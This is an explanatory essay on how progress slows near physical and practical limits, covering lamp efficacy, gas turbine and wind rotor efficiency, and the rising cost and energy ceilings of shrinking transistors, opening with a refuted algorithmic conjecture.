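Computer scientists describe a method's speed by how its number of steps grows with the input size, n. If it grows as n², doubling the input quadruples the steps. Two well-known conjectures held that no method could substantially beat n² for finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, or n³ for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted both with an algorithm that Anthropic's AI model Claude discovered, lowering the exponents to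 1.9992 and 2.9995.

For a list of a million numbers, the new exponent by itself saves about 1 percent of the steps, and the algorithm's overheads could easily outweigh that saving. But once a conjecture has been refuted, others can look for better methods. By mid-November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) had presented a simpler method for the three-number problem and used the same approach to refute the corresponding conjecture for sums of any odd number of terms from five up.

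## Lighting and turbines

Physicists can calculate ceilings for lamps, gas power plants and wind turbines without guessing how good future materials will be. The histories of these technologies therefore show what happens to progress when a limit is real. Engineers kept improving the original metric for all three technologies, but each step became harder, and they began to compete on other metrics as well.

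### Lamps before LEDs

Engineers rate a lamp by its efficacy, the lumens of visible light it gives per watt. According to HumanProgress, a website that collects long-run statistics, the economist William Nordhaus estimated in 1996 that a candle made from whale wax gives about 0.10 lumens per watt and that an early town gas lamp gave 0.25. For flames, the watts measure the energy in the fuel burned per second.

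A filament lamp heats a thin wire until it glows, and a hotter wire gives off more of its energy as visible light. Edison's first lamp of 1879 had a filament of carbonised sewing thread and gave 1.4 lumens per watt, according to Anderson and Saby's 1979 history, *The electric lamp*. By 1900, Edison believed that carbon lamps could get no better, and he was nearly right. But tungsten can run much hotter than carbon without evaporating too quickly. The first tungsten lamps gave 7.8 lumens per watt and replaced all earlier filament lamps in about ten years.

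By 1979, a 100-watt tungsten bulb gave about 17.4 lumens per watt, and halogen bulbs, which return evaporated tungsten to the filament, gave more than 20. Progress then stopped, and *LED lighting efficacy* (Pattison, Hansen and Tsao, 2018) lists 15 lumens per watt for an ordinary household bulb and 20 for a halogen one.

The melting point of tungsten explains most of this plateau. *Maximum Spectral Luminous Efficacy of White Light* (Murphy, 2013) calculates that an ideal glowing body at 2,800 kelvin, a typical filament temperature, gives 15 lumens per watt, because only 6 percent of its radiation is in the visible range. Efficacy peaks at 96 lumens per watt at 6,640 kelvin, but tungsten melts at about 3,650 kelvin, so no tungsten filament can get close to that peak.

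Fluorescent tubes avoid the problem because they don't need a white-hot solid. An electric current makes mercury vapour give off ultraviolet light, and a coating on the glass turns the ultraviolet into visible light. Manufacturers introduced the tubes in 1938. They reached 80 lumens per watt by 1979, and the 2018 article by Pattison and colleagues gives 108 for the best systems, after losses in the electronics.

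The average efficacy of all lamps in use reflects the combined effect of these techniques. *The World's Appetite for Light* (Tsao, Waide and Saunders, 2008) compiles figures for the United Kingdom over three centuries. It counts a flame's watts as the electricity a power station could have made from the same fuel.

| Year | Main light sources | Average lumens per watt |
|---|---|---|
| 1700 | candles | 0.085 |
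| 1800 | candles and oil | 0.11 |
| 1850 | gas and kerosene | 0.48 |
| 1900 | gas and kerosene | 0.76 |
| 1950 | filament bulbs | 11.6 |
| 2000 | filament, fluorescent and other discharge lamps | 53 |

The average grew by 0.3 percent a year in the eighteenth century, 5.6 percent a year between 1900 and 1950, and 3.1 percent a year between 1950 and 2000. Filament bulbs barely improved in the last period. The average kept rising mainly because people replaced them with lamps that worked on a different principle, so the long record is a series of S-curves.

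### Why white light has a lower ceiling

The lumen weights light by the sensitivity of the human eye, which peaks at green light with a wavelength of 555 nanometres. A watt of that light gives 683 lumens, more than any other colour. The eye is only 23.5 percent as sensitive to red light at 633 nanometres, so a watt of it gives 160 lumens. White light has to contain red and blue as well as green, so even a white lamp that wasted no electricity would give well under 683 lumens per watt.

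The exact ceiling depends on how good the white light has to be. Murphy took a spectrum like the Sun's and removed all wavelengths outside 400 to 700 nanometres, which gave 251 lumens per watt. Cutting more of the deep red and violet raises the figure, but colours start to look wrong, and eventually the light no longer counts as white. The highest acceptable values were about 310 lumens per watt for daylight-coloured light and 370 for warm light.

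A lamp can do better still by mixing a few narrow bands of colour. A report for the US Department of Energy, *2022 Solid-State Lighting R&D Opportunities* (Pattison, Hansen and colleagues, 2022), puts the ceiling at about 414 lumens per watt with reasonable colour quality. Murphy cites a four-colour design that reaches 408 lumens per watt, but its colour quality becomes unacceptable if the brightness of the individual colours varies by about 10 percent.

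Engineers reached high efficiencies much earlier in lamps that didn't have to produce white light. Low-pressure sodium lamps already gave more than 180 lumens per watt in 1979, but their light is pure yellow.

Over a century, filament lamps came to give 12 times as much light per watt, but this closed only 4 percent of the gap to the ceiling of 414 lumens per watt, or 0.4 percent per decade. Fluorescent tubes closed about 2 percent of the remaining gap per decade between 1979 and 2016.

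### The slowdown in LEDs

Most white LEDs combine a blue LED with phosphors, materials that absorb some of the blue light and give off green, yellow and red. In the early 2000s, these LEDs gave around 25 lumens per watt, less than a fluorescent tube. Under standard test conditions, the best cool-white ones went from about 85 lumens per watt in 2010 to about 185 in 2020, closing 30 percent of the gap to 414 lumens per watt.

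New lighting products once raised efficacy by 5, 10 or 15 lumens per watt at a time, but inside.lighting (2022), a trade publication, reported that the gains had shrunk to one or two.

Phosphor LEDs have a method limit because a blue photon carries more energy than the yellow or red one that replaces it, and the difference turns into heat. In their 2022 report, Pattison and colleagues put the practical limit for these LEDs at about 250 lumens per watt. They also set targets for phosphor LEDs and for colour-mixed LEDs, which avoid the phosphor loss by combining red, green, blue and amber LEDs.

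| Year | Cool-white phosphor LED (lumens per watt) | Average yearly gain since the previous row | Colour-mixed LED (lumens per watt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 (achieved) | 185 | – | 138 |
| 2025 (target) | 228 | 8.6 | 204 |
| 2030 (target) | 246 | 3.6 | 245 |
| 2035 (target) | 249 | 0.6 | 281 |
| 2050 (target) | 250 | 0.07 | 336 |

In the decade to 2020, gaining 10 lumens per watt took about one year. On these targets, it would take nearly three years in the late 2020s and about 17 in the early 2030s. But the report fitted logistic curves to a limit it had already assumed, so the table is not independent evidence of an S-curve.

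The International Solid-State Lighting Alliance's *SSL Industry Report 2025* (2025) lists the best commercial white LED as of late 2025 at 242 lumens per watt, for a cool light with modest colour quality. A warm version with good colour quality gave 208. LEDinside's *Ultra-efficient LEDs* reports up to 235 from an ams OSRAM product in a neutral white. These are mid-power LEDs, which are more efficient because they usually run at a lower current than the standard test uses, so 242 can't be compared directly with the 2025 target of 228. The best mid-power LEDs gave 210 in 2020, in a somewhat warmer white, so they have gained at most about 6 lumens per watt a year since then.

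The Alliance also sees signs of slowing in the European Union's product register. The share of listed light sources above 160 lumens per watt doubled from 3.8 to 7.9 percent between April 2022 and December 2023, but reached only 10.4 percent by November 2025. This is weak evidence about the technology, because the register lists what firms choose to sell. More than half of the listed products give less than 110 lumens per watt, under half of what the best LEDs can do.

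Effort has fallen too. The Alliance reports that government agencies "declared victory" from around 2023 and cut their research funding drastically. In 2024 Samsung, then the fourth-largest maker of packaged LEDs, announced that it would leave the mainstream LED business for areas with better growth prospects. So we can't attribute all of the recent slowdown to the phosphor limit, just as we couldn't attribute the disk-drive plateaus to magnetism.

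Colour-mixed LEDs could start the next S-curve, but they need efficient green and amber LEDs. One commercial green LED in the Alliance's report turns 19 percent of its electricity into light, while the best blue and red ones reach about 80 percent. A Chinese team's green LED reached 60 percent at a very low current but fell below 30 percent at a more practical current. Merrill (2024) estimated in *Lighting Research and Development Opportunities*, a presentation for the US Department of Energy, that LEDs were still about 50 percent short of their physical limits across a broader range of colours. The targets have colour-mixed LEDs catching up with phosphor LEDs around 2030, which would require more efficient green LEDs soon.

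Further gains in efficacy are also worth less to customers. A lamp that gives 800 lumens uses 53 watts at 15 lumens per watt, 10 watts at 80 and 4 watts at 200. Going from 200 to 250 lumens per watt would save another 0.8 watts. Manufacturers have therefore turned partly to colour quality and to the effects of light on sleep and health. This sometimes lowers efficacy, because the most efficient LEDs emit a lot of blue light.

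Researchers have turned to a measure with much more room for improvement, the share of a lamp's light that does something useful. According to Pattison and colleagues' 2022 report, well under 1 percent of the light from a fixture reaches anyone's eye. Doubling that share would let a building get the same visual effect with half as much light, whereas a perfect white LED would give only 1.7 times as much light per watt as the best one on sale.

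### Gas power plants

A combined-cycle plant burns gas in a turbine and uses the hot exhaust to make steam for a second turbine. No heat engine can turn all its heat into work, because it has to release some to its colder surroundings. The best possible efficiency, the Carnot limit, is 1 − Tc/Th, where Th and Tc are the temperatures in kelvin at which the engine takes in and releases heat.

With surroundings at 15 °C, the efficiency limit is 80 percent for an engine that takes in heat at 1,150 °C and 85 percent at 1,600 °C. Designers therefore tried to raise the firing temperature, the temperature of the gas as it enters the turbine. The table shows approximate figures for the best plants of each period. Definitions of both quantities vary slightly between manufacturers, so small differences between rows mean little. The last column uses a fixed ceiling of 85 percent.

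| Period | Best efficiency | Firing temperature | Share of remaining gap closed per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| mid-1980s | 48 percent | 1,150 °C | – |
| mid-1990s | 55 percent | 1,300 °C | 19 percent |
| mid-2000s | 59 percent | 1,430 °C | 13 percent |
| 2016 | 62.2 percent | 1,500–1,600 °C | 11 percent |
| 2024 | 64.2 percent | about 1,600 °C | 11 percent |

The 2016 figure comes from a plant at Bouchain in France, which set its record that April with a GE turbine. A plant at Nishi-Nagoya in Japan reached 63.08 percent in 2018, according to GE (2018), but this is gross efficiency, before subtracting the electricity the plant itself uses. Guinness World Records' *Most efficient combined cycle power plant* lists the current record as 64.18 percent, which Siemens Energy set at Keadby in England in May 2024. By industry convention, these percentages leave out the heat carried away by water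 vapour in the exhaust. Counting it would lower Keadby's figure to about 58 percent.

Efficiency rose by about 0.7 percentage points a year between the mid-1980s and mid-1990s, but by only 0.25 points a year between 2016 and 2024. The share of the remaining gap to the ceiling closed each decade fell much less and has been roughly steady since the mid-1990s. A logistic curve follows this pattern near its ceiling when effort per decade is constant.

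Higher firing temperatures became harder to reach and brought smaller gains in efficiency. A rise of 100 degrees lifts the Carnot limit by 1.3 percentage points at 1,150 °C and by 0.8 at 1,600 °C. In the table, each extra point of efficiency came with about 20 degrees of extra firing temperature in the first decade and more than 30 degrees afterwards.

Turbine blades are the main obstacle to using hotter gas, because their nickel alloys melt at around 1,350 °C. Engineers adopted several techniques from jet engines to protect the blades. They cast them as single crystals, which deform less under load when hot, and coated them with an insulating ceramic. They also sent cooler air from the compressor through channels inside the blades and out through small holes, forming a thin film over the surface. This air bypasses the flame, so more cooling cancels some of the efficiency gained from the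 higher temperature.

Higher firing temperatures explain only part of the improvement. Between the mid-1980s and 2024, they raised the Carnot limit by about 5 percentage points, while the efficiency of the best plants rose by 16. The rest came from reduced losses. Engineers improved the compressors and steam cycles, and a hotter turbine uses a smaller share of its power to drive the compressor.

The 85 percent ceiling overstates the headroom for this kind of plant. It assumes that all the heat enters at 1,600 °C, but the compressor delivers air at roughly 450 °C and the flame then heats it to 1,600. Physicists average the temperature over that range with a logarithm:

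mean temperature = (1,873 − 723) / ln(1,873/723) ≈ 1,208 kelvin

An engine that took in heat at this average temperature could reach an efficiency of at most 1 − 288/1,208, or 76 percent. This is a method limit, since a plant that took in heat differently would have a different limit. Measured against 76 percent, Keadby's remaining multiple is 1.19 rather than 1.32.

Turbine makers now also advertise flexibility, because grids with more wind and solar power need plants that can change their output quickly. Bouchain can reach full power in less than 30 minutes, according to GE. Kelsall, in *Siemens' large gas turbine breaks world record for combined cycle efficiency*, reports that the gas turbine at Keadby, a plant of almost 850 megawatts, can change its output by 85 megawatts a minute.

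### Wind turbines

A wind turbine cannot take all the energy out of the wind, because the air would then stop behind the rotor and block the air coming after it. The German physicist Albert Betz worked out the best compromise in 1920. If the wind has lost a fraction a of its speed when it reaches the rotor, it has lost 2a far behind it, and the rotor captures this share of the energy:

share captured = 4a(1 − a)²

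A bare rotor can capture at most 16/27, or 59.3 percent, of the power in the wind that would otherwise pass through the area it sweeps. This maximum, the Betz limit, occurs when the wind has lost a third of its speed by the time it reaches the rotor. A funnel around the rotor lets it capture more per square metre by drawing in air from a wider area, but large commercial turbines don't use one.

Good commercial rotors captured roughly 40 percent of the wind's energy at their best wind speed in the early 1980s, and the best now capture around 48 percent. The gap to the Betz limit shrank from 19 points to 11 in four decades, so engineers closed about 12 percent of the remaining gap per decade, close to the recent rate for gas plants. A perfect rotor would capture only 1.24 times as much energy as today's best.

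The output of each turbine rose far more than this, because engineers made the machines bigger. The average turbine installed in the United States in 2023 had a rotor 133.8 metres across, 178 percent more than in 1998–99, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. The area a rotor sweeps grows with the square of its diameter, so it increased 7.7-fold. Average tower height rose by 83 percent, to 103.4 metres. Under a common rule of thumb, wind speed increases with the seventh root of height, which makes the wind about 9 percent faster at the new height. The energy in wind grows with the cube of its speed, so each square metre of rotor receives about 30 percent more energy. Together, the larger rotor and taller tower mean that about ten times as much wind energy passes through the rotor of one turbine.

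Generators grew less, from about 0.7 to 3.4 megawatts. A large rotor on a relatively small generator reaches full power in weaker winds, so the turbine runs at full power for more of the year. This design raised the capacity factor, a turbine's yearly output as a share of what it would produce at full power all year. As a result, electricity per turbine rose about five to ten times in 25 years, and rotor efficiency contributed only a little.

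Doubling every dimension of a turbine blade quadruples the area it sweeps but makes the blade eight times as heavy. Designers have kept the weight down with thinner blades, lighter materials and software that searches for better shapes. Longer blades are also harder to move by road. The average rotor diameter grew by 2 percent in 2023, about half the average yearly rate since 1998–99, although a single year is weak evidence of a slowdown.

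Rotor size has no ceiling comparable to the Betz limit, and turbines are likely to keep growing. The National Laboratory of the Rockies' *Land-Based Wind* describes representative designs for 2035 with rotors of 148 to 196 metres, towers of 100 to 140 metres and generators of 3.3 to 8.3 megawatts. The largest rotor would sweep about 2.1 times the area of the average rotor installed in 2023, though turbines nearly that big are already on sale.

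## The rising cost of smaller transistors

The best lamps, gas plants and wind turbines are all within a factor of two of their calculated physical ceilings. Computer chips use hundreds to millions of times more energy than the physical minimum, depending on which ceiling we choose. Yet each new generation of smaller transistors now costs more and brings smaller gains, so something other than the ultimate physical ceiling must be slowing progress.

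### What shrinking a transistor used to gain

A transistor is an electrical switch. The voltage on its gate, an electrode next to a channel of silicon, controls whether current flows through the channel. A thin insulating layer separates the gate from the channel. A chip calculates by charging and discharging billions of gates and the wires between them, and nearly all the energy this uses ends up as heat.

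For about thirty years, smaller transistors were better in every respect. Robert Dennard explained why in 1974, and Etiemble (2022), in *Technologies and Computing Paradigms*, sets out the arithmetic. Each new process node shrank a transistor's dimensions to 0.7 times their previous size, which halved its area. Engineers cut the supply voltage by the same factor. The transistor also switched in 0.7 times the time, so the chip's clock could run about 1.4 times as fast. The power a transistor uses for switching is proportional to:

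C × V² × f

A transistor's switching power is proportional to CV²f, where C is the capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. When C and V fell to 0.7 of their previous values and f rose 1.43-fold, power fell to 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.43, or 0.49, of its previous value. The transistor also took up half the area, so a square millimetre of chip held twice as many transistors without giving off more heat. Between 1986 and 2003, the clock frequency and transistor count of Intel's processors each rose 200-fold, and their score on a standard benchmark rose 1,000-fold.

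This pattern, Dennard scaling, ended because the voltage stopped falling fast enough. *Field-Effect Transistors based on 2-D Materials* (2023) dates the end to 2003, at the 130-nanometre node, while *Thermodynamic Computing* (2019) dates it to 2005. According to *Trends in Processor Architecture* (2018), the voltage fell by about 15 percent per generation instead of the 30 percent that Dennard's rule required. A 15 percent drop reduces the power per transistor only to 0.72 times its previous value. Since the transistor takes up half the area, each square millimetre gives off almost 1.5 times as much heat. Five such generations would raise the heat per square millimetre about sevenfold.

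Chipmakers responded by holding the clock frequency down. Etiemble points out that processors at the 45-nanometre node ran at 3 gigahertz in 2008 and that clocks were no faster than 5 to 6 gigahertz in 2022, although the transistors of that year could have switched several times faster. Chipmakers used the extra transistors to add processor cores. As a rule of thumb, a core's performance grows with the square root of its area, so four small cores do twice as much work as one large core of the same total area and power. This only helps if programmers can divide the work among the cores. Designers also began to leave parts of the chip switched off at any one time, a practice they call dark silicon.

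### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor does not switch off completely. Some electrons always have enough thermal energy to cross the gate's barrier, so a small current leaks through. At room temperature, the gate voltage has to fall by at least 60 millivolts to make this current ten times smaller, and by at least 300 millivolts to make it 100,000 times smaller. The transistor needs more voltage on top of that to carry a strong current when it is on.

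*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews how low the voltage could go in CMOS, the standard type of circuit in today's chips. One estimate is that practical chips need about 0.5 volts, 0.2 to keep leakage low and 0.3 to deliver enough current, compared with roughly 0.7 today. Switching energy depends on the square of the voltage, so this reduction would only halve it. Theorists have calculated a minimum of 36 millivolts, but at that voltage a transistor would carry only about four times as much current when on as when off. Ho and colleagues expect that correcting the resulting errors would cancel the energy saved.

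The 60-millivolt figure is a method limit, because it applies only to switches that hold electrons back with a barrier. A switch that worked another way could beat it, but commercial processors still rely on the barrier.

### Leakage and tunnelling

Electrons can also pass through a barrier they lack the energy to cross, a quantum effect called tunnelling. Tunnelling became a problem when the insulating layer under the gate shrank to several atoms thick, which Markov describes as a practical limit. A thinner layer gives the gate better control of the channel but lets more electrons through.

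Ho and colleagues cite figures showing that leakage used about 0.01 percent as much power as switching at the 1-micron node and about 10 percent as much at 100 nanometres. The industry's roadmap from the early 2000s projected that leakage would use more power than switching by the end of the decade.

Engineers avoided the projected outcome by changing the materials and then the shape of the transistor. At the 45-nanometre node, they replaced silicon dioxide with insulators such as hafnium dioxide, which let the gate control the channel through a thicker layer. They then raised the channel into a fin, with the gate wrapped around three sides. Ho and colleagues calculate that 80 billion of the older flat transistors would leak about 520 watts even if none switched, while the same number of low-leakage fin transistors would leak about 0.01 watts. The projected limit, like the early limits on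 optical lithography, was only an apparent ceiling.

Tunnelling along the channel is harder to avoid, since no insulator can help once the channel is only a few atoms long. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* surveyed estimates of the smallest possible transistor, most of them between 0.7 and 3 nanometres. It then extrapolated the past rate of shrinking and forecast that GPUs, the processors that run most AI, would stop improving between 2027 and 2035.

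This forecast used the size in each process node's name, which it found had tracked the smallest dimension of a transistor. But these names no longer track the chip's larger dimensions. At the 3-nanometre node, neighbouring gates are about 48 nanometres apart, and the 2022 industry roadmap projected a distance of 38 nanometres in 2037. At that spacing, contacts, insulation and the length of the gate take up most of the space, so chips could stop getting denser well before the channel reaches its minimum length.

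### Wires and memory cells

Shrinking makes transistors faster but not wires. If every dimension of a wire shrinks to 0.7 of its original size, its resistance rises by a factor of 0.7/0.49, or 1.43, because its cross-section shrinks faster than its length. Its capacitance falls to 0.7 of its original value. Signal delay depends on the product of the two, so it stays the same while the transistors become 1.43 times as fast. The delay of a wire that crosses the whole chip doubles, because the wire gets thinner without getting shorter.

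*Thermodynamic Computing* reports that wire delays began to dominate in the mid-1990s. By 2004, wires also accounted for about half of the power that chips used for switching, according to Ho and colleagues, who think the wires' share has grown since. The capacitance of a centimetre of wire stayed at about 2 picofarads from 2007 to 2022. Better insulation between wires could lower it by a factor of four at most, and the best insulators are often too brittle to survive manufacturing.

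Memory is the other part of a chip that is hard to shrink. Processors keep the data they use most in static memory, or SRAM, which usually stores each bit in a cell of six transistors. Designers already make these transistors about as small as they can, and small random differences between them can make a cell lose its bit. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, has barely shrunk its cells since the N5 node of 2020, according to Le Comptoir du Hardware's *TSMC A14* (2026).

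When memory and analog circuits shrink less than logic, the density of the whole chip rises more slowly than the density of its logic. TSMC calculates chip density for a mix of 50 percent logic, 30 percent memory and 20 percent analog circuits. If logic became 1.23 times as dense and the other half of the chip stayed the same, the whole chip would be only 1.10 times as dense as before.

### Eighteen times as many researchers

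Despite these obstacles, the number of transistors on a processor kept doubling about every two years for decades. Bloom and colleagues calculated how much the research effort behind this growth increased. They added up the research spending of 30 chip firms and 11 makers of chipmaking equipment worldwide, then divided it by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. The result is the number of graduates the money could have hired, although firms spent some of it on equipment. For conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung, they counted research spending in proportion to the share of the firm's patents that concerned semiconductors.

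The effective number of researchers working to improve chips, measured as research spending divided by the wage of high-skilled workers, rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Bloom and colleagues assume that chips improved at the same percentage rate throughout, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8 percent a year. The result depends on which spending they include.

| Spending included | Fall in research productivity, 1971–2014 | Average yearly fall | Time to halve |
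|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 6.8 percent | 10.3 years |
| Only the share of each firm's spending that matches its semiconductor patents | 8-fold | 4.8 percent | 14.5 years |
| All spending by chip firms, with less weight on conglomerates and memory makers | 26-fold | 7.6 percent | 9.1 years |
| Intel alone | 347-fold | 13.6 percent | 5.1 years |

The figure for Intel is misleading, because in 1971 the firm was three years old and did 0.4 percent of the industry's research. The other figures differ by a factor of three but all show a large fall. Duplicated work could explain part of the fall, since doubling the number of researchers doesn't double the number of ideas if teams often find the same ones. Bloom and colleagues consider allowing for this by halving the growth rate of research effort, an adjustment they call extreme. That would still leave a fall of about 4.2-fold,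 the square root of 18.

An 18-fold rise over 21.5 doublings means each doubling took about 14 percent more research than the one before. If this pattern continued and the industry held its research effort constant, the time per doubling would grow from two years to nearly eight after ten more doublings.

The economist Brad DeLong wrote the Equitable Growth commentary in response to an earlier draft, which put the rise in effort at 25-fold. He points out that each doubling now adds far more transistors than it did in the 1970s. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors grew by a factor of about 3 million while effort rose 18-fold, so each researcher in 2014 added roughly 165,000 times as many transistors a year as one in 1971.

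But absolute gains depend on the choice of metric. Shrinking a feature from 10 microns to 7 removes 3,000 nanometres, while shrinking one from 20 nanometres to 14 removes 6. Both steps double the density. Research productivity would appear to have soared if we counted transistors, but to have collapsed if we counted nanometres. The percentage change is the same for both steps, which is a good reason for Bloom and colleagues to use percentages for chips.

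DeLong is right that percentage gains per researcher can fall without any ceiling. The 18-fold figure shows how much research effort had to grow to keep Moore's law going, which implies that progress would slow if spending levelled off. It doesn't show that transistors were near a limit in 2014, or even that chip research had become less useful. To see whether shrinking itself has slowed, we need to look at more recent nodes.

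### TSMC's plans to 2029

TSMC (2025) announced that its A14 node would follow N2, which went into volume production in late 2025. The company plans to start making A14 chips in 2028 and promises that they will run up to 15 percent faster than N2 chips at the same power, or use up to 30 percent less power at the same speed. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) gives the density gains TSMC has published since.

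| Node | Planned production | Compared with | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| A16 | 2027 | N2P, an improved N2 | 1.07–1.10 times (whole chip) |
| N2U | 2028 | N2P | 1.02–1.03 times (logic) |
| A14 | 2028 | N2 | 1.2 times (whole chip), 1.23 times (logic) |
| A13 | 2029 | A14 | 1.06 times (logic) |

A13 is A14 shrunk to 97 percent in both dimensions, which reduces the area by 6 percent. TSMC (2026) says that customers can move their A14 designs to A13 without changing them. A16 puts the power wires on the back of the wafer, which leaves more room for signal wires on the front. TSMC has not published density figures for A12, which will combine this technique with A14's transistors in 2029.

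Under Dennard's rule, a full node doubled density about every two years. TSMC now releases smaller improvements more often, so it makes more sense to compare density growth per year than per node. From N2 in late 2025 to A13 in 2029, density would rise 1.27-fold in about four years, or 6 percent a year. At that rate, it would take between 11 and 12 years to double. Even if research effort had not grown since 2014, this slowdown would lower research productivity almost sixfold again.

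The roadmap is more encouraging for memory. Design & Reuse's *TSMC plans A14 production for 2028* cites a reported target of less than 0.017 square microns for an A14 memory cell, more than 19 percent smaller than the 0.021 at the 2-nanometre node. IT之家's *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (2026), a Chinese news report on a TSMC forum in Munich, gives 48 megabits per square millimetre for A14, 1.28 times the density of N2P. This is consistent with SemiWiki's figure of 38 megabits for N2. If logic becomes 1.23 times as dense and memory 1.28 times, the whole chip becomes 1.19 times as dense even if the analog circuits don't shrink, which is close to TSMC's figure of 1.2. So about half of A14's density gain over N2 depends on memory cells shrinking again after years at the same size.

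Cost, as well as physics, slows progress. The most advanced chips are made with extreme ultraviolet light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Newer High-NA machines raise the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55, which makes features 1.67 times as fine at the same k₁. Intel plans to use these machines for its 14A node from 2027 or 2028, but TSMC has no plans to use them through 2029. Kevin Zhang, a senior vice president at TSMC, told Tom's Hardware that the company still gets gains from its current machines and that High-NA is "very, very expensive".

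Like the wind industry, chipmakers are also making their products bigger. TSMC can now join several chips into a package with 5.5 times the area that a lithography machine prints in one exposure, and it plans to reach 14 times in 2028. That would be about 2.5 times as much silicon per package in two years, far more than the gain from smaller transistors. The number of transistors per product can therefore keep growing quickly, but customers have to pay for the extra silicon.

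### Wafer prices and cost per transistor

Chips come from round silicon wafers 300 millimetres across. TSMC negotiates its prices privately, so published figures are estimates. HWCooling's *TSMC's 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive* collects them from China Times and Tom's Hardware. The last three rows give the year production started or is due to start.

| Node | Year | Price per wafer |
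|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2004 | $2,000 |
| 28 nm | 2014 | $3,000 |
| 10 nm | 2016 | $6,000 |
| 7 nm | 2018 | $10,000 |
| 5 nm | 2020 | $16,000 |
| 3 nm | 2022 | $18,000–20,000 |
| N2 | 2025 | about $30,000 |
| A16 | 2027 | up to $45,000 |

Prices may rise by up to another 20 percent in 2027, according to IT之家.

Between 2004 and 2014, the price of a wafer rose to 1.5 times what it had been, but the step from 90 to 28 nanometres fitted roughly eight to ten times as many transistors on it, so each transistor cost less than a fifth as much. An A16 wafer would also cost 1.5 times as much as an N2 wafer, but it would hold only 7 to 10 percent more transistors, so the cost per transistor would rise by 36 to 40 percent. An A14 wafer could cost at most 20 percent more than an N2 wafer without raising the cost per transistor.

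Analysts disagree about when transistors stopped getting cheaper. HWCooling puts it within the last decade. *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026) describes a longer plateau, with cost per transistor improving only marginally up to the N3E node, then rising clearly at N2 and A16. Bajarin estimates that a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 to make at N5 and about $11 at A16, where the plausible range runs from the high single digits to the low teens. The model is proprietary and covers only very large chips, which suffer most from defects, so smaller chips may do better. Bajarin is more confident that costs are rising than in the exact numbers. The wafer prices also support a rise, although both sources may draw on some of the same industry estimates.

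Part of the increase comes from the factories. Bajarin estimates that capacity for 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion at N5 and costs $28 to $30 billion at N2 and A16. Chipmakers used to reuse 60 to 70 percent of their equipment at the next node, but the new transistor shape and power wiring have made much of it obsolete.

Rising costs could stop transistors from shrinking before physical limits do. Bajarin thinks chipmakers would have slowed drastically if AI companies had not been willing to pay for the new nodes. A designer who found a way to pack transistors more densely would still need customers who could pay enough to cover the cost of the factory.

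### How much less energy a chip could use

The energy needed for a calculation has a true physical ceiling. Before a chip erases a bit, the bit could be 0 or 1, and afterwards it can only be 0. The second law of thermodynamics requires the chip to make up for this loss of possibilities by releasing heat. The minimum, which Rolf Landauer calculated in 1961, is:

energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

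Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, the chip temperature typically used in these calculations, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erasure, so one joule is enough for at most about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, uses this to estimate a ceiling on the efficiency of AI chips. An operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and puts out 8, so it erases at least 8. Forethought assumes 10 erasures to allow for intermediate steps. At 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule, the ceiling is 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, about 3 million times the roughly 10¹³ that today's chips manage.

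The assumption of 10 erasures is generous for an ordinary chip. According to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016), ordinary processors can erase as much as one bit per logic gate. An AND gate, for example, outputs 0 for three different pairs of inputs and keeps no record of which pair it received. Ho and colleagues describe a simple 4-bit multiplier, and the same layout for 8 bits needs about 320 gates. If each gate erased a bit, the ceiling would fall to about 10¹⁸ operations per joule. To get down to 10 erasures, a chip would have to keep nearly all its intermediate results and then undo the steps that produced them. Engineers call this reversible computing, and a chip that did it for whole calculations could exceed Forethought's ceiling, since Landauer's limit applies only to erasing.

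Ho and colleagues estimated a much lower limit, for chips that keep working the way they do now. They assumed digital circuits that store information as electric charge, waste that charge at every switch, and keep memory separate from the processor. The energy per operation then has two main parts:

energy = (switches × energy per switch) + (wires × length × capacitance per metre × V²)

A reliable switch needs 10 to 100 times the Landauer minimum energy, because with less, random thermal motion would flip it too often. "Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors" assumes 30 to 3,000 switches per 4-bit operation, an equal number of wires, and voltages between 0.1 and 0.6 volts. At the middle of each range, switches and wires use about the same amount of energy. Thousands of random combinations drawn from these ranges gave a typical result of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, with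 a standard deviation of about a factor of five in either direction.

Forethought cites this work as leaving room for a 200-fold improvement, based on comparing the limit with Nvidia's H100, a 2022 GPU, on 16-bit numbers. The energy for a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so the 4-bit limit becomes 2.9 × 10¹⁴ for 16-bit numbers, against 1.4 × 10¹² for the H100. Forethought's own figure of 10¹³ for today's chips gives a different multiple, which depends on the number of bits that figure is for.

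| Ceiling | Operations per joule | Remaining multiple from 10¹³ |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer limit, 10 erasures per 8-bit operation | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 3 million |
| Landauer limit, one erasure per gate | about 10¹⁸ | about 90,000 |
| Current methods, 4-bit operations | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 470 |
| Current methods, 8-bit operations | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 120 |

The energy efficiency of GPUs has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that rate, a 200-fold headroom would last about 21 years and a 3-million-fold one about 58. Smaller transistors alone no longer keep up with this trend. TSMC's A14 uses 30 percent less power than N2, which means 1.43 times as many operations per joule in about three years, when the trend requires 2.2 times. *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (Shilov, November 2026) reported a smaller saving of 23 percent against N2P.

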